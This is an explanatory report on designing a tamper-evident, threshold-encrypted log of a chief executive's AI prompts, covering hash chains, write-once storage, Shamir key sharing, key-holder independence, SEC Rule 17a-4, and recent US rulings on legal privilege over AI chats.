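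The scheme is most useful against a chief executive who decides to hide a conversation after having it, much as Changhan Kim deleted his chats. If he plans ahead, he can have an engineer keep copies of the old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine deletes them, so somebody other than the company would have to control that part of the software. They also say their method isn't necessary where a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the machine can send each entry away as it writes it. A sealed log should normally work that way, with forward integrity as a backup for outages.

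### Write-once storage

Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent a deletion. Preventing one requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Modern write-once storage is usually an ordinary disk controlled by software that refuses to alter or delete a file until its retention period ends. SEC Rule 17a-4 gives American brokers the option of keeping their records this way. The protection depends on the settings. Some services offer a weaker lock that an administrator with special permission can lift, and a stricter one that no customer account can shorten.

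Even with the strict lock, an administrator can undermine the log in several ways. He can send new entries to an unlocked folder or give them a retention period of one day. He can upload a second file with the same name, which readers may open instead of the original. On some services he can close the account, or stop paying and let the provider close it. If he has the only copy of the decryption key, he can destroy it and make the locked files unreadable.

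The custodian would detect the first few of these tricks by regularly comparing the checkpoints with the storage. Closing the account is harder to counter, and the simplest protection is for the custodian to own the account.

### Guessing and erasing prompts

Someone who has the hash of a short prompt may be able to work out the prompt by guessing. Suppose the log contained a bare hash of the question "Can we remove Ana Ruiz from the board?" Someone with the hash could write a thousand versions of the question for each of ten directors, hash them all, and look for a match, which would confirm the exact wording. At the speed of Nakrani's checks, the 10,000 guesses would take about an eighth of a second.

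The chain formula avoids this by using the encrypted entry, but the encryption must include some randomness. The key holders may well publish the encryption key and keep only the decryption key secret. If the same text always produced the same encrypted entry, an outsider could encrypt guesses with the published key and compare the results with the logged entries. Standard encryption methods prevent this by adding a random number.

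Some designs hash the readable text instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this so an auditor can confirm that a decrypted record matches the original. For short prompts, such a design needs a salt, a long random number that the software adds to the text before hashing it. Anyone trying to guess the prompt would then have to guess the salt too, and a 32-byte salt has 2^256 possible values. The salt has to stay sealed with the entry, since anyone who obtained it could go back to guessing the prompt alone.

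The company may also have to erase an entry, for example because the executive pasted an employee's medical report into a prompt. It can do this by destroying the entry's decryption key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the report. Deleting the encrypted text would break the chain, because a verifier needs it to recompute the entry's fingerprint, and write-once storage wouldn't allow the deletion anyway.

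*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides which actions an AI agent may take. The fingerprints in its log cover a hash of each message rather than the encrypted message, so the software can erase the encrypted text without breaking the chain. It also adds an entry recording the erasure. The remaining hash would need a salt, though, or someone might still work out a short erased message by testing guesses against it.

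Destroying a key can fail to erase a record if the software can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can therefore receive just three keys. But if the company deletes one event's key, the software can recreate it as long as the batch key exists. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key and preserve access to the other events in the batch some other way. Independent random keys would make erasure simpler, but somebody would have to store hundreds of thousands of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

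Erasure can also be used to destroy evidence. If the chief executive could order the destruction of the key to the question about the directors, nobody could read the question, but the log would still pass every test. Destroying a key should require more than one person, and the log should record who approved it and why.

### Recent implementations

Four systems from 2026 use these methods to record work done with AI:

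| System | Time per entry | Tampering tests | Protection if someone rewrites the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani's AuditWeave | 22 microseconds | Detected all 2,000 changes | None built in |
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | At most 30 microseconds, including the decision itself | Passed software tests with edits and deletions | Operator must lodge the latest hash elsewhere |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds (median) | Detected all changes, including split versions | Checkpoints on a blockchain |
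| Ojewale and colleagues' prototype | Not reported | Not reported | Outside checkpoints proposed as an option |

Speed isn't an obstacle. At 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) each, the executive's 230,000 entries a year would take about 11 seconds of computing. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but their plain logging took 20, so the real difference is smaller. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a checkpoint. Each record used 512 bytes, or about 118 megabytes a year for the same executive, not counting the encrypted text.

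The perfect detection scores come from limited tests. Nakrani ran 500 randomized trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, but acknowledges that a hash chain catches such changes by design, so the trials show only that the software works as intended. No trial included a culprit who recomputes the chain afterwards, and Nakrani leaves outside checkpoints to future work. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten split versions, and their system caught all ten with blockchain checkpoints but none without them. Their main tests used synthetic workloads, and they explicitly did not aim for completeness.

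None of the four is a ready-made sealed log. Ojewale and colleagues left confidentiality out of scope, so their prototype doesn't encrypt anything. Kodathala's gateway encrypts its records under a master key that the gateway holds, so whoever controls the gateway can read them.

Three of the four also leave outside checkpoints to the operator or to later work. That may be acceptable when the threat is a hacker or a careless employee, but not when it is the operator's own boss. Adding the checkpoints needn't be a large project. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added a transparency log to a public directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. The company would still need an outsider willing to keep the checkpoints and compare them with the log.

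## Who holds the log and who holds the keys

A custodian that held both the encrypted log and the key could read the chief executive's prompts at any time without being noticed, because reading an entry doesn't change its hash. If the company held the key, the chief executive could ask for it. So the custodian should store the log but not hold the key, and several key holders with no access to the log should each have a share of the key. To read an entry improperly, someone would then have to persuade both the custodian and several key holders.

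### Sealing one entry

Suppose the question about the two hostile directors is entry 4,211. The logging software encrypts the entry with a random key generated for it alone. It then wraps the entry key, which means encrypting it with a public key. Anyone can wrap a key this way, but unwrapping it takes the matching private key, which exists only as shares. The software sends the encrypted entry and the wrapped key to the custodian and deletes its own copy of the entry key.

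Because each entry has its own key, the key holders can open one entry without opening the others. If a single key opened the whole log, an investigator with good reason to read one entry could read all of it.

Each wrapped key takes up about a kilobyte, so the keys for the executive's 230,000 entries a year need 230 megabytes. The company should keep them out of write-once storage, because it would erase an entry by destroying its wrapped key. The hash chain should include a fingerprint of each wrapped key, so that nobody can make an awkward entry unreadable by swapping its key for an invalid one undetected.

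The logging software is vulnerable because it handles the text before encrypting it. If the custodian runs that part of the gateway, one of its programmers could add code that secretly keeps a copy. The company and the custodian should both approve every version of the software, and it should run in a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which version is running.

### Splitting a key among five holders

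The usual way to split a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each would have to carry 252 keys, so Shamir uses a curve instead.

Three points determine a parabola. To let any three of five people recover a secret, someone draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret, then tells each person its height at a different point other than zero. Any three people can work out the parabola and read off the secret, but two can't, because many parabolas pass through their two points.

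Say the secret is 42 and the random numbers are 17 and 5:

```
q(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x²   (mod 97)
```

"Mod 97" means adding or subtracting 97 until the result is between 0 and 96. The five shares are the values of q at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 41 | 93 | 58 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

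```
3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 1 × 41 = −55, and −55 + 97 = 42
```

The multipliers depend only on which holders take part. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would use 6, −8 and 3 and also get 42.

If holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out that the secret is holder 3's share plus 1. But that share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the secret could be too, and they have learned nothing about its value. Splitting a real key works the same way but uses a prime number of more than 75 digits instead of 97.

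In this example, whoever drew the parabola knew the secret. Distributed key generation removes the need for that person. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the American standards agency, describes it as a procedure in which several parties contribute randomness and end up with shares of a key that nobody assembled. Such procedures are easy to get wrong. The cryptographers' professional association, IACR (2024), announced a paper showing that one of the few published versions for elections was insecure.

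### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

If three holders pooled their shares as above, whoever combined them would have the private key and could unwrap every entry key in the log. Threshold decryption avoids this because the holders use their shares separately and nobody combines them.

One well-known method uses powers of a public number `g`, again keeping only the remainders after dividing by a large prime. If the private key is `s`, the public key is `Y = g^s`. To wrap an entry key, the software picks a new random number `r`, stores `R = g^r` beside the entry, and locks the entry key with `Y^r`. Because `Y^r` equals `R^s`, anyone who can compute `R^s` can unlock the entry key.

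Holder 1 computes `R^s1` from her share `s1` and hands over only the result. Holders 2 and 3 do the same with theirs. Someone then combines the three results with the multipliers from the example:

```
(R^s1)^3 × (R^s2)^(−3) × (R^s3)^1 = R^(3·s1 − 3·s2 + s3) = R^s
```

This unlocks only entry 4,211, because every entry has its own `r`. The shares stay secret because no known method can compute `s1` from `R^s1` in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Each holder can also keep a list of the entries it has helped to open, so if an investigator opened more entries than the trigger allowed, at least three holders' lists would show it.

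A large quantum computer could recover the key shares, so someone who copied the log today might be able to read it years from now. Brandão and Peralta's call invites threshold schemes that resist quantum computers, but standards are not close. NIST held its third round of preview talks in September and October 2026 and had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. A company that wants a quantum-resistant sealed log now would have to choose a method before the submissions are publicly reviewed.

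### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose that in a given year each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of leaking or misusing its share. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a justified request arrives, and that one holder's troubles have no bearing on another's. If any three can open the log, wrongful opening is possible when three, four or all five go bad:

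```
10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116
```

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The result is about 0.12 per cent. The same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a chance of about 0.86 per cent that at least three holders are unavailable, which would block a justified opening.

| Holders needed, out of five | Wrongful opening possible | Justified opening blocked |
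|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three is the only threshold that keeps both risks below 1 per cent. The figures for wrongful opening somewhat overstate the risk, because three shares leaked to three different thieves wouldn't open anything, and a thief with three shares would still need the encrypted entries.

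Blocking, where a missing key share prevents the log from being opened, is the easier risk to overlook. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election in which the votes could be counted only if three trustees combined their parts of the decryption key. One trustee irretrievably lost his part. The association voided the election, started a new one and said it would require only two of the three trustees in future (IACR, 2025). If each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, that change cuts the risk of failure from 27 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Losing access to the log would be harder to fix than a voided election, because nobody can recreate a chief executive's old prompts. The key holders should therefore practise on a dummy entry every few months, so that they discover a lost share while the others can still open the log.

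The risk grows over time, because a share that leaks this year is still useful next year. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its share each year, then after ten years each has a 40 per cent chance of having leaked it, and there is a 32 per cent chance that at least three have. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new parabola with the same secret and give everyone a new share. Old and new shares don't combine, so a thief has to collect three from the same set. With a yearly refresh, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 per cent. But the holders have to destroy their old shares, since any three from one set still reveal the key.

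All of this assumes that the holders are independent, and a chief executive who appoints them can remove that independence. Suppose he picks five people who will do whatever he asks, and there is a 5 per cent chance that he will ask them to open another executive's entries. Each holder is as likely to misuse a key as before, but now all five would do so together. The risk of wrongful opening rises to 5 per cent, about 43 times the original figure.

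He doesn't need all five. This table gives the chances if he controls some of the holders and the others behave as before:

| Holders he controls | He can open the log | He can keep it shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column probably matters more, since an executive with something to hide wants his own entries to stay sealed. With even two friendly key holders, he has a better than one-in-four chance of that. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares so that he could sign cheques alone. Letting the chief executive choose three key holders has the same effect, even though the log still has five holders.

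### Candidates for custodian and key holder

A holder's independence depends on its financial ties, who can end the arrangement, and what the holder might do with the contents. Whoever holds the log also sees when entries arrive and how large they are, which can be revealing even when the text is unreadable.

| Candidate | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What it could gain by reading | What traffic alone might reveal to it |
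|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow agent | The company | The company, under an ordinary contract | Secrets to sell, at the risk of its whole business | Little, because it knows little else about the company |
| Outside law firm | The company | Usually the general counsel, who may report to the chief executive | An advantage for its other clients | That a deal or dispute is under way |
| Auditor | The company | The audit committee, at an American listed company | Evidence for its audit | A burst of work just before the accounts close |
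| Board committee | The company | The board or shareholders, whom the chief executive may influence | An advantage in a boardroom fight | A busy weekend before a board vote |
| Trust or foundation | Its endowment, if it has one | Whoever appoints its trustees | Influence over the company | Little, unless its trustees are close to the company |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | The government | Evidence for unrelated cases, or political leverage | How he reacts to its inquiries |

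The escrow agent looks like the best custodian because storage is its business and it has the least context for interpreting the traffic. The company pays the agent and can dismiss it, but a contract can deal with both weaknesses. The company could pay several years' fees in advance and agree not to replace the agent without the consent of three key holders. A departing agent would have to hand over the whole log, and its successor would check the log against the checkpoints.

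The software can hide much of the traffic by padding entries to a few standard sizes, mixing all the covered executives' entries together and adding dummy entries at quiet times. A second custodian should keep a copy of the encrypted entries, because an agent that refuses to hand them over can block an opening even if all five key holders agree.

The other candidates are better suited to holding keys, since a key holder needn't see any traffic before an opening. If the law firm, the auditor, the board committee, a foundation and a regulator each held one share, the company would be paying the first three, who are enough to open the log or keep it shut. The foundation could instead hire and pay the law firm, which must not also work for the company. The company would then pay two holders, the foundation would control two shares, and the government would have one.

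That works only if the foundation is separate. If the chief executive sits on its board or chose its trustees, he may influence four of the five. The regulator's share will probably attract the most opposition, particularly from people who fear government misuse of AI more than corporate misuse. But a government with one share out of five could not read the log or block an opening by itself.

### Brokers' records and the outside promise

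American stockbrokers already work under a rule on who can get at a firm's records if the firm won't cooperate. Rule 17a-4 long required brokers with electronic records to engage a third party that could download them and would give regulators access if the broker didn't. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, proposed giving that job to a senior officer of the firm instead. Commenters on an earlier rule had complained that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". NCC Group, whose business then included escrow services, replied that an independent route to the records gave brokers a reason to cooperate from the start.

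As a compromise, the amended rule that SEC (2022) published lets a broker designate either an unaffiliated third party or one of its own executive officers to make the promise. The officer can appoint up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three specialists to help, all of whom must report to the officer directly or indirectly. The amendments also let brokers replace write-once storage with a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, so that the original record can be recreated.

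The executive-officer option would defeat the purpose of a sealed log, because a covered executive or his subordinate would control access to the evidence. The option may suit brokers, since their regulators examine records routinely and would quickly notice a refusal, but nobody routinely asks to see a sealed log.

The rule also differs from a sealed log in how it treats encrypted records. Cloud companies told the SEC that they couldn't promise to produce records that their customers had encrypted. The SEC now lets them promise instead to help regulators as far as they can and not to obstruct them, but only if the broker can access and decrypt its own records without the provider's help. A sealed log would fail that test by design, so a company with legal duties to keep and produce certain records would need to store those separately.

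The rule is useful here because it has the outsider file its promise with the regulator. A sealed log's custodian could likewise make its promise to all five key holders, so that the chief executive couldn't release it from its duties by quietly renegotiating. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), contract terms that let a service provider withhold, delete or discard a broker's records are inconsistent with Rule 17a-4. A custodian's contract should also forbid it to withhold, delete or discard the log, even when the company hasn't paid its bill.

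### Source code in escrow

Until the 2022 amendments, Rule 17a-4 also let brokers place in escrow the source code and file formats needed to read their records. The SEC removed this option after receiving no comments on the proposal. Source-code escrow is more familiar from software contracts, in which a company deposits its human-readable code with an agent, and a customer that depends on the program can obtain the code if the company collapses or stops maintaining it.

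Problems usually start with the release conditions. A bankruptcy filing is easy to verify, but a customer and a supplier can argue for months about whether slow repairs amount to a failure to maintain the software. The agent can't judge who is right, so contracts commonly let the supplier object. The agent then keeps the code until the parties settle or an arbitrator or court decides, and the customer can't repair the program in the meantime.

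A chief executive under suspicion would have a strong incentive to object to the log being opened, and if an objection were enough to stop the process, he could delay the opening until it no longer mattered. A named body should therefore have to rule on any objection by a deadline. The key holders need something they can check, such as a signed decision from that body, so that they don't have to decide for themselves whether he has committed "serious misconduct".

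### The Clipper chip and the danger of stored keys

The strongest technical objection to a sealed log comes from an older argument about government access to encrypted messages. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed to let the authorities decrypt what it protected. Under related proposals, trusted third parties would have held copies of people's keys and handed them over in response to a warrant. The government abandoned these efforts in 2000.

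When officials revived the idea of guaranteed access, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that stored keys create concentrated targets. A thief, who could be an employee of the organisation that holds the keys, gets everything they unlock. As an example of lawful access backfiring, the paper describes Chinese agents hacking into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the Americans were watching.

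Much of their case depends on scale and speed. They considered systems for entire populations, with hundreds of thousands of developers and many governments demanding access, while a sealed log might cover twenty people at one company, all using the same gateway. Secret surveillance is also hard to test openly, but executives covered by a sealed log know about it, and outsiders can test it with dummy entries.

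How quickly the keys are needed matters even more. Abelson and colleagues say that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that police demands for rapid access made this impractical. A board investigation can usually wait a few days for three people to fetch their shares of the key from safes, so the sealed log can use both precautions.

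The log is still a concentrated target, and in one respect it is more dangerous than a population-wide system. Nearly everything in it would interest a rival or a foreign intelligence service, while a population-wide system would contain mostly dull messages. How much danger the log adds depends on what the company would otherwise keep. A thief would probably go first to readable copies of the chief executive's chats if the company already keeps them on its servers. But if the company deletes those copies after thirty days, the sealed log keeps messages for years that would otherwise be gone.

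Abelson and colleagues also object that storing keys prevents forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each decryption key right after use so that a later theft can't expose older data. A sealed log can't do this, because someone may need to read an entry years after the executive wrote it. The company can switch to a new public key every year, and the holders can destroy their shares of each old private key when that year's entries expire. But if the company keeps entries for seven years, each holder's safe will contain shares of seven keys. A thief who got into three of those safes and copied the custodian's files could read about 1.6 million entries from this one executive.

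## Legal privilege and the executive's prompts

Some log entries will repeat what the company's lawyers told the chief executive, since people paste legal advice into AI models to summarise it or turn it into an email. Legal privilege might stop investigators from reading such an entry even after a valid trigger. A court might also decide that the company gave up its privilege by putting the entry in the log or by opening it. The company's opponents in unrelated lawsuits could then read the advice.

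### Privilege and work product

In American law, attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer if they intend to keep it confidential, do so, and are communicating to get or give legal advice. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so a chief executive can't make a failed safety test privileged by telling a lawyer about it.

A separate rule protects work product, which is material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents prepared by or for a party or its representative, who needn't be a lawyer. An opponent can still get ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and theories much more strongly.

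A client usually waives attorney-client privilege by telling an outsider what the lawyer said. Work-product protection is harder to waive, because disclosure normally ends it only if the material goes to an opponent or to someone likely to share it with an opponent.

Most of what a chief executive asks a model meets neither test. According to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), business use by non-lawyers who don't expect a lawsuit will likely get no protection. The question about removing two hostile directors is probably in this category, because the chief executive is asking software for tactics.

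English law has two kinds of privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client whose dominant purpose is legal advice. Since *Three Rivers (No 5)* in 2003, only the people a company authorises to seek and receive that advice have counted as the client. A chief executive normally qualifies, but an assistant who types the chief executive's prompts may not. Litigation privilege also covers communications with third parties, if they are made for the dominant purpose of a lawsuit that has started or that the client reasonably expects.

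Privilege is narrower in the European Commission's competition investigations. It covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it doesn't cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers. The Commission could therefore demand a general counsel's advice that an American court would protect. Member states have their own rules for other kinds of cases.

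### Whose privilege it is

Legal privilege over a company's conversations with its lawyers belongs to the company rather than to its managers. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the former lawyer of a bankrupt commodities broker refused to answer a regulator's questions, citing privilege. The bankruptcy trustee waived the broker's privilege, and the US Supreme Court upheld the waiver. The court explained that control of a company's privilege passes to new managers when they take over. The old managers can't assert it against their successors' wishes, even over their own conversations with the company's lawyers.

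The privilege belongs to the company, so a chief executive whom the board has fired can't use it to keep his log entries sealed. But while he is still in office, he or a general counsel who reports to him will usually decide whether the company asserts it. The log's rules should give that decision to independent directors whenever a trigger concerns him.

An executive can sometimes claim personal privilege over a conversation with the company's lawyer, but the test from *In re Bevill* (1986), a federal appeals court decision that other courts have followed, makes this difficult. He has to show that:

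- he approached the lawyer for legal advice;
- he made clear that he wanted it for himself and not for the company;
- the lawyer agreed to advise him personally, knowing that a conflict might arise;
- they kept the conversation confidential; and
- it did not concern the company's general affairs.

A chief executive's questions about his board would almost certainly fail the last requirement. If he hires his own lawyer, perhaps for a divorce or because of his own criminal exposure, the privilege over that lawyer's advice belongs to him without having to pass this test.

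Directors have their own right to see the company's privileged material. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Morgans Hotel Group to stop withholding such material from one of its directors, who was suing over a deal. The court treated a director as a joint client of the company's lawyers during his time on the board. It recognised that his access can be limited if he agreed to restrictions in advance, if the board openly forms a special committee with its own lawyers, or if he and the company have become such clear adversaries that he can't reasonably expect to remain a client of the board's lawyers.

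One of the two hostile directors could therefore ask to see the legal advice the chief executive received about her. If he is also a director, as chief executives often are, he could demand to see the company's advice about opening his own log. To prevent this, the board should openly form a committee that excludes him and has its own lawyers before the investigation begins.

### Heppner, Warner and the rulings that followed

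On February 10, 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether a person could withhold their own AI chats from an opposing party.

The New York case involved Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and he later shared them with his lawyers. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), he used the free public version. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the government agreed to keep the documents separate and not inspect them until the judge ruled.

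In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gave three grounds for denying attorney-client privilege to Heppner's chats with Claude. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner was not using Claude to obtain legal advice, since his lawyers hadn't told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff conceded that the third ground was perhaps a closer call, and wrote that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of privilege. He also ruled that sending them to the lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

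The judge also denied work-product protection, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, which didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an expert who helps a lawyer. In a footnote especially relevant to executives, he wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

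The other case was in Michigan, where Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and its parent company without a lawyer. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the demand because it was late and the information had little or no relevance, and because work-product protection applied anyway. He reasoned that Warner hadn't waived the protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she hadn't disclosed anything to an opponent.

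In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) extended similar protection in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* to a plaintiff in Colorado who also had no lawyer. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers. But she made the plaintiff name his AI tool so that the company he was suing could find out whether he had exposed its confidential information.

In a dispute between two automotive companies, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court held on June 3, 2026, that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in preparation for a lawsuit can be work product. But after privately reviewing the conversations the plaintiff had withheld, he ordered it to hand over some pages that didn't qualify, along with any discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026).

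Foley & Lardner describe this as a rejection of the New York court's view that sharing work product with an AI waives protection, but Rakoff didn't hold that. He denied work-product protection because no lawyer had prepared or requested the documents, and his remark about waiver concerned attorney-client privilege. The courts disagree instead about whether a client who has a lawyer can create work product alone.

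Courts continued to disagree through June. The day after the Texas ruling, a New York state court blocked subpoenas for a litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). Later that month, a Massachusetts judge found no work-product protection in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*. In that case, a businessman had asked his romantic partner to have ChatGPT answer a letter about a possible loan default and hadn't consulted his lawyer, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*.

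A chief executive resembles Heppner and Shealy more than Warner, because he has lawyers available and often won't consult them before typing a prompt. The Texas ruling is his best precedent because the party was a company, but the court relied on broadly worded state rules. None of these decisions gives him attorney-client privilege over his own brainstorming.

### Models that the company runs itself

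None of these cases involved a chief executive using his own company's model, where the argument that such use breaks confidentiality should be weaker. Heppner gave his information to Anthropic, an outsider, but when the head of an AI company pastes his general counsel's advice into the company's own model, the advice stays inside the company. Katten thinks this part of the Heppner ruling likely wouldn't apply to confidential internal systems, and A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026) also suggests that closed business tools may be different.

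Confidentiality alone doesn't create privilege. The company's model isn't a lawyer, and a question about boardroom tactics isn't a request for legal advice just because it's asked on a private system. Business contracts don't always guarantee confidentiality either. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* contends that several products marketed to businesses offer no more legal protection than the consumer services in Heppner's case.

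Under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), privilege can cover outside experts who help a lawyer advise a client. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* suggests that the same reasoning might cover an AI tool if a lawyer directs its use and the provider must keep the material confidential. A general counsel could therefore ask the chief executive to use the model to prepare a chronology for a particular lawsuit, and record the request.

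A deferential general counsel might tell the executive to use the model for "all legal matters", and he could then claim privilege over half the log. The claim shouldn't succeed, because a court would still ask why he wrote each prompt, but it could leave investigators arguing about thousands of entries. To limit this, the instruction should name the legal matter and expire when the matter ends.

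Advice from the executive's personal lawyer is at greater risk. A&O Shearman cite *Scott v. Beth Israel Medical Center* (2007), in which a man lost privilege over emails to his own lawyer because he sent them through his employer's system, whose policy disclaimed any privacy. A chief executive who pastes his divorce lawyer's advice into the company's model might lose privilege in the same way. He could reasonably argue that a sealed log gives him more reason to expect privacy than an email system his employer can search at will, but that argument is untested.

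In late 2026, it was still unclear whether prompts to company-run AI tools were legally protected from disclosure. On November 3, Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) described the case law as limited and warned that business safeguards don't necessarily establish privilege or work-product protection.

### Waiver by deposit

Depositing an encrypted entry with a custodian probably doesn't waive privilege, because waiver normally requires disclosure and the custodian can't read the entry.

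Dominguez Braswell's ruling gives this some support. She observed that nearly all electronic communication passes through third-party systems, and that using them doesn't forfeit all privacy. But she relied partly on cases about police searches, and she was ruling on work product protection, which is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege.

An opponent's best response would be to cite Heppner's case. Judge Rakoff relied on the fact that Anthropic's policy allowed it to disclose the chats, without finding that it had done so. An executive whose log is sealed also knows from its rules that outsiders may someday read his entries. If those rules give a regulator access to everything after a trigger, a court could conclude that he never had a reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

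The rules should therefore state that a deposit isn't consent to disclosure, and they should bind the custodian and key holders to confidentiality. They should also keep privileged text from outsiders, even after a trigger, unless the owner of the privilege waives it or a court orders its release. This weakens the log somewhat, but it gives the company a much better answer to the argument about Anthropic's policy.

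Even if logging does not waive privilege, it can conflict with a court order. Dominguez Braswell barred the parties from putting confidential information from the lawsuit into AI tools unless the provider's contract met certain conditions. The conditions included limits on training and on disclosure to third parties, according to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, and deletion on request, according to A&O Shearman. A sealed log sends a copy to a custodian and keeps it in write-once storage, so a company under a similar order would need the judge's permission to log such material, or would have to keep it out of the model. Destroying the log entry's encryption key might satisfy a deletion clause, but the company should ask the judge before relying on that.

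### Waiver by opening

Opening a log is riskier than keeping it sealed, because somebody reads the text. If the readers are independent directors, or lawyers those directors hire for the company, the privilege should survive because they are entitled to see the company's legal advice. Voluntarily showing that advice to a regulator usually waives the privilege, because the regulator is outside the company.

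Companies have often asked courts for an exception called selective waiver, which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in 1978, in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*, but most other federal appeals courts have since rejected it.

In *Columbia/HCA* (2002), a hospital company gave the Justice Department internal audits of its billing under a confidentiality agreement. The Sixth Circuit held that private parties suing the company could also obtain the audits. The company had waived attorney-client privilege by disclosing them to an outsider, and work-product protection by disclosing them to an adversary. In *Qwest* (2006), the Tenth Circuit also rejected selective waiver, so a company that had given federal agencies more than 220,000 pages of protected documents could not withhold them from private plaintiffs.

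A board that voluntarily gives a regulator its lawyers' advice may waive privilege over it, making it available to any shareholder who sues. Even honest directors would therefore have a good reason not to cooperate. Disclosure that a court compels over the company's objection generally isn't a waiver, so a board might reasonably prefer to wait for an order.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a case before the court doesn't waive privilege. The order also binds other federal and state courts, whereas a private agreement binds only the people who sign it. But a board investigation may begin months before anyone sues, when there is no court to issue the order. The rule's drafters considered a separate protection for companies that share documents with government agencies, but left it out.

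Opening one entry could also expose others. Under Rule 502(a), if a company deliberately discloses privileged material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, the waiver can extend to undisclosed material on the same subject that should in fairness be considered with it. A company that releases only favorable advice may therefore have to release the rest of the advice on that subject.

English courts are more lenient and let a company give a privileged document to a regulator, in confidence and for a limited purpose, without losing privilege against everyone else. But a plaintiff could argue in an American court that the disclosure waived privilege. A company with offices in both countries should plan for the stricter American rule. Its safest course is to have someone screen opened entries for privileged passages before any outsider reads them.

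### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege doesn't protect communications in which a client seeks or uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. This exception depends on the client's intentions, so it can apply even if the lawyer didn't know about the crime or fraud. Privilege still protects a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer about defending himself over a past crime.

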